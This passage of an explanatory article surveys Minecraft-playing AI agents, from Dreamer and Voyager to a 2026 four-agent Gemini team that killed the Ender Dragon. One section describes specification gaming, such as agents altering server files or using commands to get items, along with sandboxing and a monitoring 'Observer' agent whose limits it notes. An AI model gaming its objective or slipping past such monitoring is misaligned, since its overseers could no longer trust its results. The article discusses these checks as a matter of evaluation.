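Faster mining and simple crafting also made the task easier than ordinary Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues defend the faster mining by arguing that holding down a button for a long time isn't what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge for AI. The rival algorithms played under the same conditions and found no diamonds, so the changes alone don't explain the result. But the changes make it hard to compare DreamerV3 with VPT's agent, which mined at normal speed and crafted with the mouse.

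Jeff Clune told Scientific American that DreamerV3's result was "a major step forward for the field" and that the dragon was an even bigger target. As with VPT, training an agent to kill the dragon would have required more milestones and much longer episodes. The Gemini run lasted as long as 54 of DreamerV3's episodes, with no resets. If the agent's route included getting diamonds, it would also have been able to practise the next step in only one episode out of 250.

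### Dreamer 4: diamonds without practice in the game

The next version learned from human recordings again and no longer practised in the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) chose this approach with robots in mind. A half-trained robot can damage itself or its surroundings, so it would be safer to learn from existing recordings and practise only on predictions. They used 2,541 hours of play by OpenAI's paid players, recorded with key presses and mouse movements, and kept a tenth for testing.

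In the first of three training phases, the world model learned to predict the video from the players' actions. It generates each new frame by refining random noise in four passes, while similar models often take 64. This makes it fast enough to run in real time on one graphics processor.

In the second phase, the researchers extended the network to also predict what the players did and when they completed any of 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore or placing a furnace. This produced an imitation policy that could follow a task instruction and a reward model that could detect success.

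In the third phase, the policy practised in the world model. Each practice run started from a moment in the recordings, and the reward model scored what happened. Training then minimised

½ × (average of log π over disappointing moments) − ½ × (average of log π over the others) + 0.3 × KL(π, π_imitation),

where log π is the log-probability of the action taken, and a moment is disappointing if the return was below the estimate. The first two terms make actions less likely after bad results and more likely after good ones, and ignore how good or bad the results were. The last term, much like the penalty in VPT, keeps the policy close to what people do. That is especially useful here, because a policy that strays far from the recordings reaches situations that the world model has never seen and may predict badly.

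The agent first played the real game when the researchers tested it over 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each, in random worlds. It played through the screen interface and found diamonds in 0.7% of the episodes.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience used in training | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of recorded human play, less a tenth kept for testing |
| Practice in the real game | Throughout training | None |
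| Input | 64 × 64 picture, inventory, health | 640 × 360 picture |
| Actions | 25 choices, including ready-made crafting | Keyboard and mouse |
| Mining speed | Increased | Normal |
| Length of an episode | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The two success rates are close, but Dreamer 4's task was harder in most respects. It had to read its inventory from the screen, drag items to craft and hold the button down to mine. It did have twice as much time, although its successful episodes averaged only 20.7 minutes, about as long as an experienced player takes. The 0.7% rate is based on about seven diamonds, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. Mirror has since done better with OpenAI's recordings.

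Dreamer 4 did not plan the route to the diamond itself. During the test, a written list of 25 tasks told it what to do next, beginning with logs and planks and ending with "mine diamond". Hafner and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the agent, and their results show how much the instructions contributed:

| Version of the agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
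| World model and imitation, no task instructions | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 and imitation, with instructions | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| World model and imitation, with instructions | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| The same, plus practice on predictions (Dreamer 4) | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

With task instructions, the agent made an iron pickaxe in one of every six episodes, up from almost none. Practising on predictions raised that rate by another 12 percentage points, and only the version that had practised found any diamonds. Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, had learned from far more data, but learning to predict Minecraft video was better preparation for playing the game.

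To test the world model separately, the researchers had a person play inside it, with the network generating every frame in response to the keyboard and mouse. The player completed 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat and fighting monsters. In Oasis, an earlier neural-network simulation of Minecraft, the player completed five. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's world model had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

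Some of OpenAI's players had reached the Nether and the End, which a player must visit to kill the dragon. In another experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained a world model on video from all three dimensions but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld. They then tested how well it predicted the effects of actions in the Nether and the End. On a measure of pixel accuracy, a model given all the actions did better than one given none, and this model achieved 76% of that improvement. A world model may therefore be able to learn how the End responds to a player mostly from video without recorded actions. The researchers did not train an agent to play there. They suggested that future work add long-term memory, language understanding and a way for the agent to break long tasks into goals by itself.

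## Language models that plan and write programs

Large language models already have some of what Dreamer 4 lacked. They can follow written instructions and break a long task into smaller goals, and a simple program can give them long-term memory by saving text and adding it to later prompts. From early 2023, several research groups used models such as GPT-4 to control Minecraft characters without training them further. These models' knowledge of the game comes from text, mostly the web pages in their training data. Such a model can state that mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe before it has ever played, while DreamerV3 had to learn this by trial and error.

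Before each reply, the model receives a text prompt, which the researchers' software updates during play with the agent's inventory, the outcome of its last action and useful notes from earlier. The model replies in text, which other software has to turn into movement. In some systems, the model writes a plan of small tasks, such as "mine three logs", and a separate controller carries them out. In others, the model writes code, which a library such as Mineflayer runs in the game.

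### How Voyager works

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft by having GPT-4 write Mineflayer programs. The agent's only overall goal is to discover as many different things as possible, so it chooses its own tasks. It follows the same loop for each task, as in the paper's example of a stone shovel.

The loop starts with GPT-4 choosing a task. It receives the agent's inventory, surroundings and position, along with lists of completed and failed tasks, and proposes one new task in a short fixed format, such as crafting one stone shovel. Wang and colleagues instruct it to propose something novel that is not too hard for the agent's current equipment. For example, an agent that starts in a desert should collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron. They call this way of choosing tasks an automatic curriculum. They keep the early prompts short,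 and add details such as health, hunger and the time of day only after the agent has completed 15 tasks. From then on, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, also supplies background by generating questions about the game and answering them with help from wiki pages.

GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. The prompt contains the agent's state, general advice on the task, ready-made helper functions and up to five programs the agent wrote earlier for similar tasks. GPT-4 must explain what went wrong in the last attempt, if there was one, then write a plan, then write the code.

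Voyager runs the function in the game and collects the messages that come back. A stone shovel takes one block of cobblestone and two sticks. In the example, the agent was two sticks short and also lacked the two planks needed to make them. The helper functions reported both shortages in the game's chat. Voyager copied the messages into the next prompt, and GPT-4 rewrote the function. The new version counts the sticks and, if there are too few, counts the planks. If there are too few planks as well, it chops down an acacia log and makes planks from it. It then makes the sticks and the shovel.

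GPT-4 also receives programming errors as feedback. In one example, it tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft. The program stopped with an error message that there was no such item, and its next version crafted a wooden axe instead.

A separate call to GPT-4 then acts as a critic. It receives the task and the agent's state after the program has run, and judges whether the agent succeeded. For the shovel, it only has to check the inventory. Some tasks leave less direct evidence, so the prompt includes worked examples. For example, an agent that was supposed to kill a zombie and now has rotten flesh has presumably done it. If the critic judges that the agent failed, it adds advice for the next attempt. After four failed attempts, Voyager adds the task to its list of failed tasks and chooses another, though it can return to the failed task later.

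When the critic accepts the result, Voyager adds the program to its skill library, a store of working programs that it can reuse. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and another model converts the description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. For a new task, Voyager converts a description of the task in the same way and retrieves the five programs with the closest descriptions. Wang and colleagues checked 309 of these searches. The right program came first in 80.2% of them and was among the five in 96.5%.

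A later program can call the shovel program in a single line, so the agent can build complicated skills from simple ones. Adding a program also doesn't change the old ones, whereas VPT's agent could lose old skills as it learned new ones.

### What Voyager achieved

Wang and colleagues gave Voyager three runs of 160 prompting rounds each and compared it with three general methods for language-model agents. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT divides a large goal into smaller ones. Voyager collected 63 different items on average, AutoGPT collected about 19, and ReAct and Reflexion never collected more than five in any run. The next table shows how many rounds each method needed to make its first tool of each material.

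| Method | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct and Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

The diamond tool was a sword, and that run produced no diamond pickaxe. Another run picked up an ender pearl, but none of the three item lists includes obsidian or anything from the Nether.

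According to the paper's abstract, Voyager progresses up to 15.3 times faster than earlier methods. That figure comes from making a wooden tool, which took Voyager 6 rounds and AutoGPT an average of 92 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 72. The comparison is weak because AutoGPT's results varied so much and because the rival methods were developed for text-based tasks. Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft themselves, and instructed them only to explore and get as many items as possible.

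The tests in which researchers removed one part of Voyager at a time are more informative. When they replaced the automatic curriculum with tasks picked at random from 101 items, the agent discovered 93% fewer items, because many of the tasks were out of reach when they came up. Without the critic, it discovered 73% fewer. It found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. A fixed list of ten tasks leading to a diamond also did worse than the automatic curriculum, but the researchers measured the number of different items found, which a list aimed at one item was unlikely to maximise.

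The skill library made little difference to wooden and stone tools, but without it the agent later stopped finding much that was new. In a further test, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory, asked for a particular item and had GPT-4 divide the job into steps. With the library from its earlier play, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three attempts and needed 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed every time with its own code but succeeded once with Voyager's library.

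Voyager reliably made a diamond pickaxe when asked for one, but rarely made diamond tools when it chose its own tasks. It also filled a bucket with lava in all three attempts, which makes it possible to reach the Nether without diamonds.

### What people supplied

Voyager wrote its own skills, but it built them from functions that people had written. The prompt for writing code included nine of these helper functions, for exploring in one direction until something turns up, mining a named block, crafting an item, placing a block, smelting ore, killing a creature, and looking into, taking from or filling a chest. The mining function finds the nearest matching blocks, walks to them, digs them out and picks up what they drop. The prompt required GPT-4 to use these functions instead of Mineflayer's own digging and crafting commands.

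The prompts also contained some knowledge of the game, such as that iron ore is usually underground. One instruction limited GPT-4's block searches to a distance of 32 and was followed by the words "Do not cheat". An agent under this limit can still detect ore behind rock, but only nearby.

The agent lost little by dying, because it respawned on the closest ground with its inventory intact. After each program, the software also picked up the agent's crafting table and furnace so that the agent didn't leave them behind.

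The curriculum prompt ruled out building, planting and trading because the critic could not check such tasks from a text description. The version of GPT-4 that Wang and colleagues used could not process images. In a demonstration, Voyager built a Nether portal with help from a person, who either looked at the structure and described what was wrong or divided the work into small steps. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends Voyager to use images, also cites the text-only model as the reason the original curriculum focused on collecting resources, from wood to diamond.

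GPT-4 also had gaps in its knowledge of the game. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which the game did not have, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The critic occasionally failed to recognise that string in the inventory meant the agent had killed a spider.

### Planners that leave the playing to a controller

Other groups used the language model only for planning. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used Codex, an OpenAI model for code, as the planner and a neural network trained to imitate play to control the character. When a step fails, the system, called DEPS, describes the situation in words and prompts Codex to explain the failure, then to correct the plan. For instance, if the plan was to mine a block with a wooden pickaxe, Codex might explain that the block requires a stone one and add a stone pickaxe to the plan.

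DEPS also includes a selector, a second trained network that chooses between goals the agent could pursue next. It predicts the number of steps, μ, that each goal would take from where the agent is standing, and picks goal g with probability

P(g) = exp(−μ(g)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′)),

where the sum covers all the available goals g′. Nearby goals are therefore much more likely to be chosen. An agent that needs wood on a savanna will go for an acacia and not search for an oak.

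On 71 tasks, DEPS succeeded 48.6% of the time on average, compared with 25.8% for the best of five other planning methods with the same controller. Correcting the plan was essential for harder goals. On tasks that required iron, success rose from 0.6% with the original plan to 12.6% with as many corrections as the model could handle. DEPS got a diamond within ten minutes, the hardest task, in 0.59% of attempts.

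Execution limited DEPS more than planning did. Wang, Cai and colleagues also tested it in a text-only version of Minecraft that keeps the crafting recipes and mining rules but requires no movement or aiming. There it obtained the diamond in 50% of attempts, so its planner, Codex, produced a workable plan about half the time. In the real game, with STEVE-1 as the controller, the success rate was 1.84% because the controller nearly always failed at some step of the plan.

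Yuan, Zhang and colleagues trusted the language model even less in *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (2023). Their system, Plan4MC, used ChatGPT once, before play began, to list what each of 55 skills requires, uses up and produces. Crafting a stone pickaxe, for example, requires a nearby crafting table and uses up three cobblestones and two sticks. The researchers checked the list against a Minecraft database and corrected six mistakes. An ordinary search program then worked backward from the goal through these requirements to make a plan, and searched again after every step in case something had failed.

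Plan4MC's agent learned to find, mine and fight through rewards over 7 million steps of practice, or about 97 hours of play. It made an iron pickaxe in 17% of 30 attempts, though it started with some tools and blocks broke faster than normal. On ten tasks that required iron ore, its average success rate was 26.7%. When Yuan and colleagues had ChatGPT plan interactively with the same trained skills, the average was 3.0%. When they kept the search program but didn't let it replan after a failure, the average was zero. The language models of 2023 evidently made too many mistakes in long plans, but an agent with a correct plan still failed if it couldn't recover when a step went wrong.

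### Replacing the trained controller with scripts

In *Ghost in the Minecraft*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the weak controller with a handwritten one. Their agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as explore, approach, mine, craft and dig down, and a script carries out each one. The approach script finds a path with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. The agent detects objects with simulated laser rays and receives data on the blocks in a small cube around it, but doesn't use the game's picture.

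GPT-3.5 plans by looking up the goal in a collection of recipes and wiki pages and listing the materials and tools it requires. It repeats this for each item on the list until it reaches items that require nothing else. This produces a tree with the diamond at the top and logs near the bottom, which the agent works through from the bottom up. For each item, GPT-3.5 writes a list of actions and revises it if one fails. The system saves the lists that worked, and after five successes GPT-3.5 condenses them into one general plan for future use.

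Zhu and colleagues measured the contribution of each part by adding them one at a time, with 40 ten-minute games for each version:

| What the planner had | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| The scripted actions only | 0% | 0% |
| Plus the tree of goals | 2.5% | 0% |
| Plus feedback on failed actions | 20% | 5% |
| Plus recipes and wiki pages | 57.5% | 35% |
| Plus memory of successful plans | 95% | 67.5% |

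The wiki pages raised the diamond rate sevenfold. They gave the planner details such as how deep to dig, which an agent trained by reward has to discover for itself. The final rate was more than three times that of VPT's agent, but the comparison overstates the newer system's advantage because Zhu and colleagues used scripts instead of a mouse and raised the simulator's block-breaking speed to 100.

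With no time limit, the agent obtained each of 262 Overworld items at least once, while earlier agents had together obtained 78. Its success rates ranged from 100% for most wooden and stone goods to 25% for obsidian and 1% for a golden apple. The list excluded items that require trading with villagers, opening treasure chests or finding special structures. According to the planner's instructions, structure generation was also switched off in Minecraft. That setting removes strongholds, so the agent could not have found an End portal.

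### Better memory, same hands

Later planners mostly improved the memory. *JARVIS-1* (2023) presents a planner that adds a memory to a model for both text and images. *Optimus-1* (2024) describes an agent with two kinds of memory, a graph of how items depend on one another and a pool of summarised past experience. One module plans from the graph, another uses the experience to reflect on the agent's progress, and a controller acts. The memory made the language models tested with it two to six times as successful.

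*MineEvolve* (2026) introduces a system that learns from failures as well as successes. After each small task, it records what changed and computes a progress score:

p = λ₁ × M / (ε₁ + M) + λ₂ × I / (ε₂ + I) + λ₃ × G,

where M measures how much the agent moved about, I how much its inventory changed and G how far it got with the task itself. The λs are weights, and the εs are constants that keep large changes from dominating the score. If p is low and the task is unfinished, the agent counts as stuck.

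A language model turns successful stretches of play into skills and repeated failures into remedies. If the agent keeps walking around near a block of ore without getting any, the remedy might be to clear the blocks in the way or take another route. The system rejects remedies too vague to carry out, such as "try again". It rewrites only the unfinished part of the plan.

*MineEvolve* also compares its system with several older planners on the same 70 tasks. The older planners in the next table all used STEVE-1 as their controller. The hard tasks involved iron, redstone (Minecraft's version of electrical wiring), diamonds and armour.

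| Planner | Hard tasks with Qwen3.5-Flash | Hard tasks with GPT-5.5 | All tasks with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | 9.7% | 11.9% | 31.7% |
| JARVIS-1 | 22.6% | 25.1% | 44.0% |
| Optimus-1 | 27.2% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| MineEvolve | 34.1% | 40.2% | 54.9% |

Switching the language model from Qwen3.5-Flash to GPT-5.5 added between two and six percentage points on the hard tasks. The planner's design mattered much more, since MineEvolve beat DEPS by 28 points when both used GPT-5.5. Even MineEvolve failed nearly a quarter of the easy tasks, which involved wooden, stone and golden items. GPT-5.5 can surely work out the steps for making a wooden tool, so most of those failures probably came from STEVE-1.

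A planner's success is limited by whatever carries out its plans, and STEVE-1 was no better at using the mouse in 2026 than in 2023. Voyager, by contrast, performed far better with a better language model, because the model wrote the code that controlled the player. Agents that write programs therefore had more to gain as language models became much better at programming over those years.

The systems also differ in how much people built for them:

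| System | What people built or trained | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Prompts and nine helper functions | Diamond tool in 1 run of 3; diamond pickaxe in 3 attempts of 3 when asked |
| DEPS | Example plans, a trained controller and a trained selector | Diamond in 0.59% of attempts |
| Plan4MC | A corrected list of skills, a search program and skills trained by reward | Iron pickaxe in 17% of attempts |
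| Ghost in the Minecraft | Scripted actions, a wiki collection and a memory | Diamond in 67.5% of attempts; all 262 Overworld items |
| JARVIS-1 | A memory; STEVE-1 as controller in the 2026 comparison | 25.1% of hard tasks, up to diamond equipment |
| Optimus-1 | A graph of items and a memory of experience; STEVE-1 in the same comparison | 31.4% of the same tasks |
| MineEvolve | A progress monitor and a store of skills and remedies; STEVE-1 | 40.2% of the same tasks |

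The percentages from different papers are not directly comparable, because mining speeds, time limits and starting items varied.

### Teams of agents

All of these agents played alone. *Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera.AL, instead describes Minecraft societies of 10 to more than 1,000 agents. An agent in such a society has to talk and act at the same time, and its words need to match its actions. It shouldn't, for example, promise a neighbour food while walking off to mine. Altera.AL designed an architecture called PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration) to keep an agent's outputs coherent while it interacts with people and other agents in real time.

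The agents took on specialised roles without being assigned them, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion. Altera.AL calls the results preliminary. They concern how a society of agents develops and don't show whether a group can complete a long job together, such as killing the dragon.

*Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) presents MINDcraft, a system in which language-model agents can run code, use tools and talk with people and one another. It also presents MineCollab, a benchmark of crafting, cooking and construction tasks that agents have to cooperate to finish. The best models at the time struggled with both the practical reasoning and the communication. They did worse when they had to explain detailed plans to each other, which an agent working alone doesn't have to do.

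MINDcraft agents, like Voyager, act through Mineflayer. According to *MineCEraft* (2026), which tests MINDcraft agents as construction engineers, the model first writes a plan and then turns it into JavaScript using a predefined skill library. The library provides common actions from the start, whereas Voyager had to write and test the programs in its own library.

### Did any of them kill the dragon?

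Most of these systems had no chance to reach the Ender Dragon. Voyager's curriculum avoided building tasks, Ghost in the Minecraft played in worlds without strongholds, and the tasks in *MineEvolve* stopped at diamond equipment and armour. Some benchmarks went a little further. *Orak* (2025), which tests language models on a range of video games, asks Minecraft agents for eight items, from a crafting table to a Nether portal. Every attempt uses the same seed and starting position, so its results don't show how well an agent would do on other maps.

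*Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) includes the whole game in its benchmark. One task is to obtain a diamond from scratch, with 10 milestones along the way. Another is to kill the Ender Dragon, which adds 14 more, including obsidian, a blaze rod, an ender pearl, an Eye of Ender and a block of stone from the End. An agent doesn't have to reach the milestones in a strict order.

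Faldor and colleagues reviewed research on language-model agents in October 2026 and cited no paper that reported a dragon kill. They write that the long tasks in this research centre on the Overworld technology tree, with diamond tools as a typical goal. They don't mention *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, which came out the same month, so their review doesn't show whether an agent in that study killed the dragon. The earlier kills they cite came from two community projects in 2026.

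## How the Gemini team was set up

The agents that killed the dragon worked much as Voyager had in 2023, with a language model writing programs that Mineflayer ran in the game. DeepMind used a far stronger model, four players instead of one, and much less scaffolding around the model.

That model, Gemini 4 Argon, is a general-purpose system. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026 as Google's frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Moon (2026) reported in *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* that it was the first of the Gemini 4 family. Kavukcuoglu announced its release to the public on 13 October, two days before the Minecraft paper came out.

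Argon takes in text and images and writes text. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, a page of test results. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and a million of them fill about 1,500 pages.

### One cycle of play

An agent decides what its character should do next and writes a JavaScript program to do it. Mineflayer runs the program, and the character moves, digs or fights. The agent then reads the program's text output, including any error message, and writes the next program.

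A minimal Mineflayer program for mining one block of iron ore looks like this:

```js
const id = bot.registry.blocksByName.iron_ore.id
const ore = bot.findBlock({ matching: id, maxDistance: 64 })
const { x, y, z } = ore.position
await bot.pathfinder.goto(new goals.GoalGetToBlock(x, y, z))
const pick = bot.inventory.items().find(i => i.name === 'stone_pickaxe')
await bot.equip(pick, 'hand')
await bot.dig(ore)
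console.log('Mined iron ore at', x, y, z)
```

The first three lines find the nearest iron ore within 64 blocks and get its coordinates. The fourth makes the character walk there, the next three put a stone pickaxe in its hand and dig, and the last reports success. If there is no ore in range, the search returns nothing, and the program stops with an error at the third line. An agent that reads the error can write a new version that explores first. In the DeepMind run, 22% of programs ended in an error.

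The team wrote 2,783 programs in 27 hours and 14 minutes, so each agent started a new one every 2 minutes and 20 seconds on average. Programs ran for an average of about 56 seconds, which means an agent had one running about 40% of the time. Half ran for less than 33.5 seconds, but some ran much longer and raised the average. Agents presumably spent most of the remaining time reading, reasoning and writing.

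VPT's agent, which acted 20 times a second, would have chosen about 2,800 actions in one such cycle. A Gemini agent had to write all its quick reactions into the program beforehand. Code can check a character's health many times a second and make it eat or run away, but only if the agent included that check. A Minecraft server runs in real time, so a monster can attack a character while its agent is still deciding what to do.

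### What the agents received

Faldor and colleagues gave each agent the standard Mineflayer library, its documentation and the pathfinder plugin. The plugin can find a way around obstacles, dig through blocks in the way, bridge gaps or build a column of blocks to climb. An agent could therefore send its character hundreds of blocks away with one command.

The written instructions gave the objective, to defeat the Ender Dragon, in one paragraph. The rest was general guidance on how to work, with nothing about the game.

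Each agent had a private memory for its own notes and access to a memory shared by the whole team. Each agent wrote about 700 programs, so fitting the entire run in a context window of a million tokens would have left about 1,400 tokens per program for the code, the reasoning behind it, its output and messages from teammates. Notes let an agent keep the location of a portal or a lesson from a failed program without rereading everything that had led to it.

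The agents could also message teammates during play through Minecraft's ordinary chat, while notes in the shared memory could still be read hours later. Communication was still a weak point for the language-model agents in the 2025 MineCollab benchmark.

The agents also had the tools they normally use for software work, including web search. DeepMind ran the agents on dedicated cloud machines, separate from the game.

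### What they did not receive

Nobody gave the agents a strategy, a route to the dragon or a list of milestones. DreamerV3 had needed rewards for 12 items on the way to a diamond, and Dreamer 4 had followed a written list of 25 tasks. The Gemini agents had to work out for themselves that they needed blaze rods and ender pearls. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could draw on a great deal of knowledge about Minecraft and Mineflayer from Argon's training data.

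The researchers did not assign roles either, so the agents had to agree on who would do what. They also had no skill library and no helper functions written for the run. The comparison with Voyager shows how much software DeepMind left out:

| | Voyager (2023) | Gemini team (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 for simpler jobs | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Players | One | Four, in the same world |
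| Overall goal | Discover as many different things as possible | Kill the Ender Dragon |
| Choice of the next task | A curriculum prompt asking for something new and not too hard | Left to the agents |
| Human-written code for playing | Mineflayer and nine helper functions | Mineflayer and its pathfinder plugin |
| Reuse of earlier work | A skill library that automatically retrieved five programs | Private and shared memory, which the agents managed |
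| Judging success | A separate GPT-4 critic | Left to the agents |
| Advice about Minecraft in the prompts | Some | None |
| After death | The agent kept its items | The agent dropped its items |

One of Voyager's nine helper functions did everything in the sample program above, while the Gemini agents had to write such functions themselves. Argon is good enough at programming that this is a fairly small job, so the missing helpers probably mattered less than the missing curriculum and critic. Voyager's software decided when to plan, when to check a result and when to give up on a task, but the Gemini agents had to make all those decisions themselves for more than a day.

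Faldor and colleagues say Gemini killed the dragon without "other game-specific tools written by humans". The word "other" is needed because Mineflayer and pathfinder are themselves game-specific tools written by people, and they handle walking, aiming and crafting. DeepMind can say only that it used both as published and added nothing to them.

### The game settings

The agents played release 1.20.4 of Java Edition, the version of Minecraft for personal computers. They played in an ordinary survival world on Easy difficulty, generated from a random seed that nobody had scouted.

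DeepMind disabled cheat commands, and none of the agents used server commands. The usual rules on death applied, but a teammate could collect what a dead character had dropped.

The team had an advantage over a person playing alone. Four characters can search in four directions or gather four materials at once. In the End, the others can keep fighting after one dies. Minecraft does not make the dragon tougher when there are more players.

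### The Observer and the records

An agent told only to reach a goal may satisfy the goal's wording in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call specification gaming. In Minecraft, it could try to alter the server's files or use a command to obtain items. To prevent this, DeepMind restricted the game programs so that each could control only its own agent's character and could not start other software or write files.

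DeepMind also ran a fifth agent, the Observer, which did not play. It watched the session for cheating and specification gaming and wrote a report. The researchers checked a sample of the logs by hand. Neither the Observer nor the researchers found any cheating.

The Observer was DeepMind's own agent, so its report is not independent confirmation, and the manual check covered only part of the logs. The server log is stronger evidence of the kill because it doesn't depend on any agent's judgement. DeepMind recorded every program, message and game event, so it could also do a fuller check.

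The researchers watched the run on a live dashboard and could have stopped it from there at any time. They report that they had no reason to intervene, which is the basis for calling the run autonomous. People chose the goal, tools and settings beforehand, and the agents did the rest.

### Whether the agents looked things up

Because the agents had web search, they could have read a guide to the dragon fight or copied someone else's Mineflayer program. Faldor and colleagues report that no game program made a network request, and that neither the chat nor the Observer's report mentions a web source. But they do not give a separate count of searches made with the agents' other tools, so an agent could still have searched the web between programs without telling its teammates.

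Written advice can help an agent a lot, as the wiki pages did in *Ghost in the Minecraft*. But that system used GPT-3.5, and Argon has much more knowledge of the game without looking anything up. Copied code would be a bigger problem for DeepMind's account than written advice, because DeepMind says the agents wrote every program they ran.

### What the run cost

Faldor and colleagues estimate that the tokens cost about $520, which is $19 per hour of play or 19 cents per program. The estimate leaves out the cloud machines and the researchers' time.

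Companies charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. A language model keeps no memory between steps, so the agent's software has to resend the earlier text each time. Google can store its processing of text the model has already read, and it charges 95% less for this text, which is called cached input. The discount matters for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because most of what the model reads at each step is text it has read before.

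According to Google Cloud, Argon's prices per million tokens were as follows:

| | Until 30 November 2026 | From 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Output, including reasoning | $10.00 | $20.00 |

The lower prices were a promotion. At the standard prices, the same tokens would cost about $1,040. The agents must have written fewer than 52 million tokens, because that much output alone would have cost the full $520 at the promotional prices. The same sum would have paid for 5.2 billion tokens of cached input.

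## The 27-hour run, step by step

The four agents controlled players named janesick, auratian, gyldenia and bulicame. The run lasted about 81 days of game time, since a Minecraft day takes 20 minutes. Faldor and colleagues timed each step from the moment the first agent ran its first program:

| Time into the run | Step |
|---|---|
| 0h10 | janesick proposes roles in the chat |
| 0h14 | First iron tools |
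| 1h42 | Nether portal lit |
| 4h17 | First blaze rods |
| About 5h30 | 15 ender pearls in a shared chest |
| 10h43 | First Eyes of Ender |
| 10h46 | Position of the stronghold calculated |
| 13h17 | End portal lit |
| 13h33 | First player in the End |
| About 17h30 | All four players leave the End to reset the dragon |
| About 21h | auratian identifies the healing crystals as the problem |
| 26h34 | Last of the ten crystals destroyed |
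| 27h14 | Dragon dead |

The team started with no items and took thirteen and a half hours to reach the End, then about as long again to kill the dragon.

### Roles, iron and a portal

Ten minutes into the run, janesick proposed a way to divide the work. Within a minute auratian replied with a different plan, and gyldenia answered "Copy that!" Each agent soon settled into its own job. gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, while bulicame dug for diamonds. janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the Nether portal.

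The first iron tools came only four minutes after janesick's proposal, so the division of labour probably contributed little to them. It helped more with the portal. auratian found 55 blocks of lava in the village where the team had its base, over five times as much as a portal frame needs, and gyldenia brought flint, buckets and bread. The team had also found diamonds, and janesick placed obsidian blocks in the frame, so a player had presumably mined the obsidian with a diamond pickaxe.

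janesick placed the last block of the frame, and auratian lit it two seconds later. An agent usually needs much longer than two seconds to read a message and write a program. auratian therefore probably had a program running already that was waiting for the frame to be complete.

### Pearls and blaze powder

The team looked for both ingredients of the Eyes of Ender, pearls and blaze powder, at the same time. janesick found a Nether fortress with a blaze spawner, a cage that keeps producing blazes. The agents built a shelter beside it and named it the South Pillbox. The other three players hunted Endermen for pearls in a warped forest, a part of the Nether where Endermen are common.

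The agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, too low for Endermen, which are almost three blocks tall. When an agent inside looked at an Enderman, the Enderman teleported toward it to attack but could not get in. The agent could then fight it without leaving the shelter.

The Minecraft Wiki recommends this trick, a two-block ceiling, as protection against Endermen, so the agents may well have got the idea from Argon's training data. They still had to write programs that built the shelters and won the fights. The agents in the MineDojo study almost never beat an Enderman. Five and a half hours into their run, the Gemini agents had 15 pearls, enough to fill all twelve sockets of an End portal.

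Blaze powder took much longer. The team had its first rods at 4h17 but no eyes until 10h43. The agents kept losing powder on the way back to the Overworld. janesick burned to death carrying twelve portions, exactly enough for a full portal. A Ghast, a large floating monster that shoots exploding fireballs, also destroyed a pile of dropped items. Teammates can't recover items destroyed by fire or explosions.

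The agents tried to learn from these losses. After the Ghast attack, auratian posted a rule for the whole team, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause of the loss and a fix. The agents also used basalt to fill a gap that a Ghast had blown in their bridge over a lava lake.

### Calculating where the stronghold was

To find the stronghold, janesick threw two eyes of ender from different places. Each eye flies only about 12 blocks, according to wiki.ronlab.site's *Eye of Ender*, and a human player usually judges by sight where the two paths would cross. janesick wrote a program that read each eye's position every 50 milliseconds, for up to four and a half seconds, and calculated where the paths would cross.

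Minecraft describes a position on the map with two numbers: x, which increases toward the east, and z, which increases toward the south. janesick's first line started at (17.5, −164.5) and had the direction (0.3237, −0.9461), which is mostly north and a little east. The direction has length 1, because 0.3237² + 0.9461² is 1 to within rounding. A point t blocks along the line is therefore at

x = 17.5 + 0.3237 t
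z = −164.5 − 0.9461 t.

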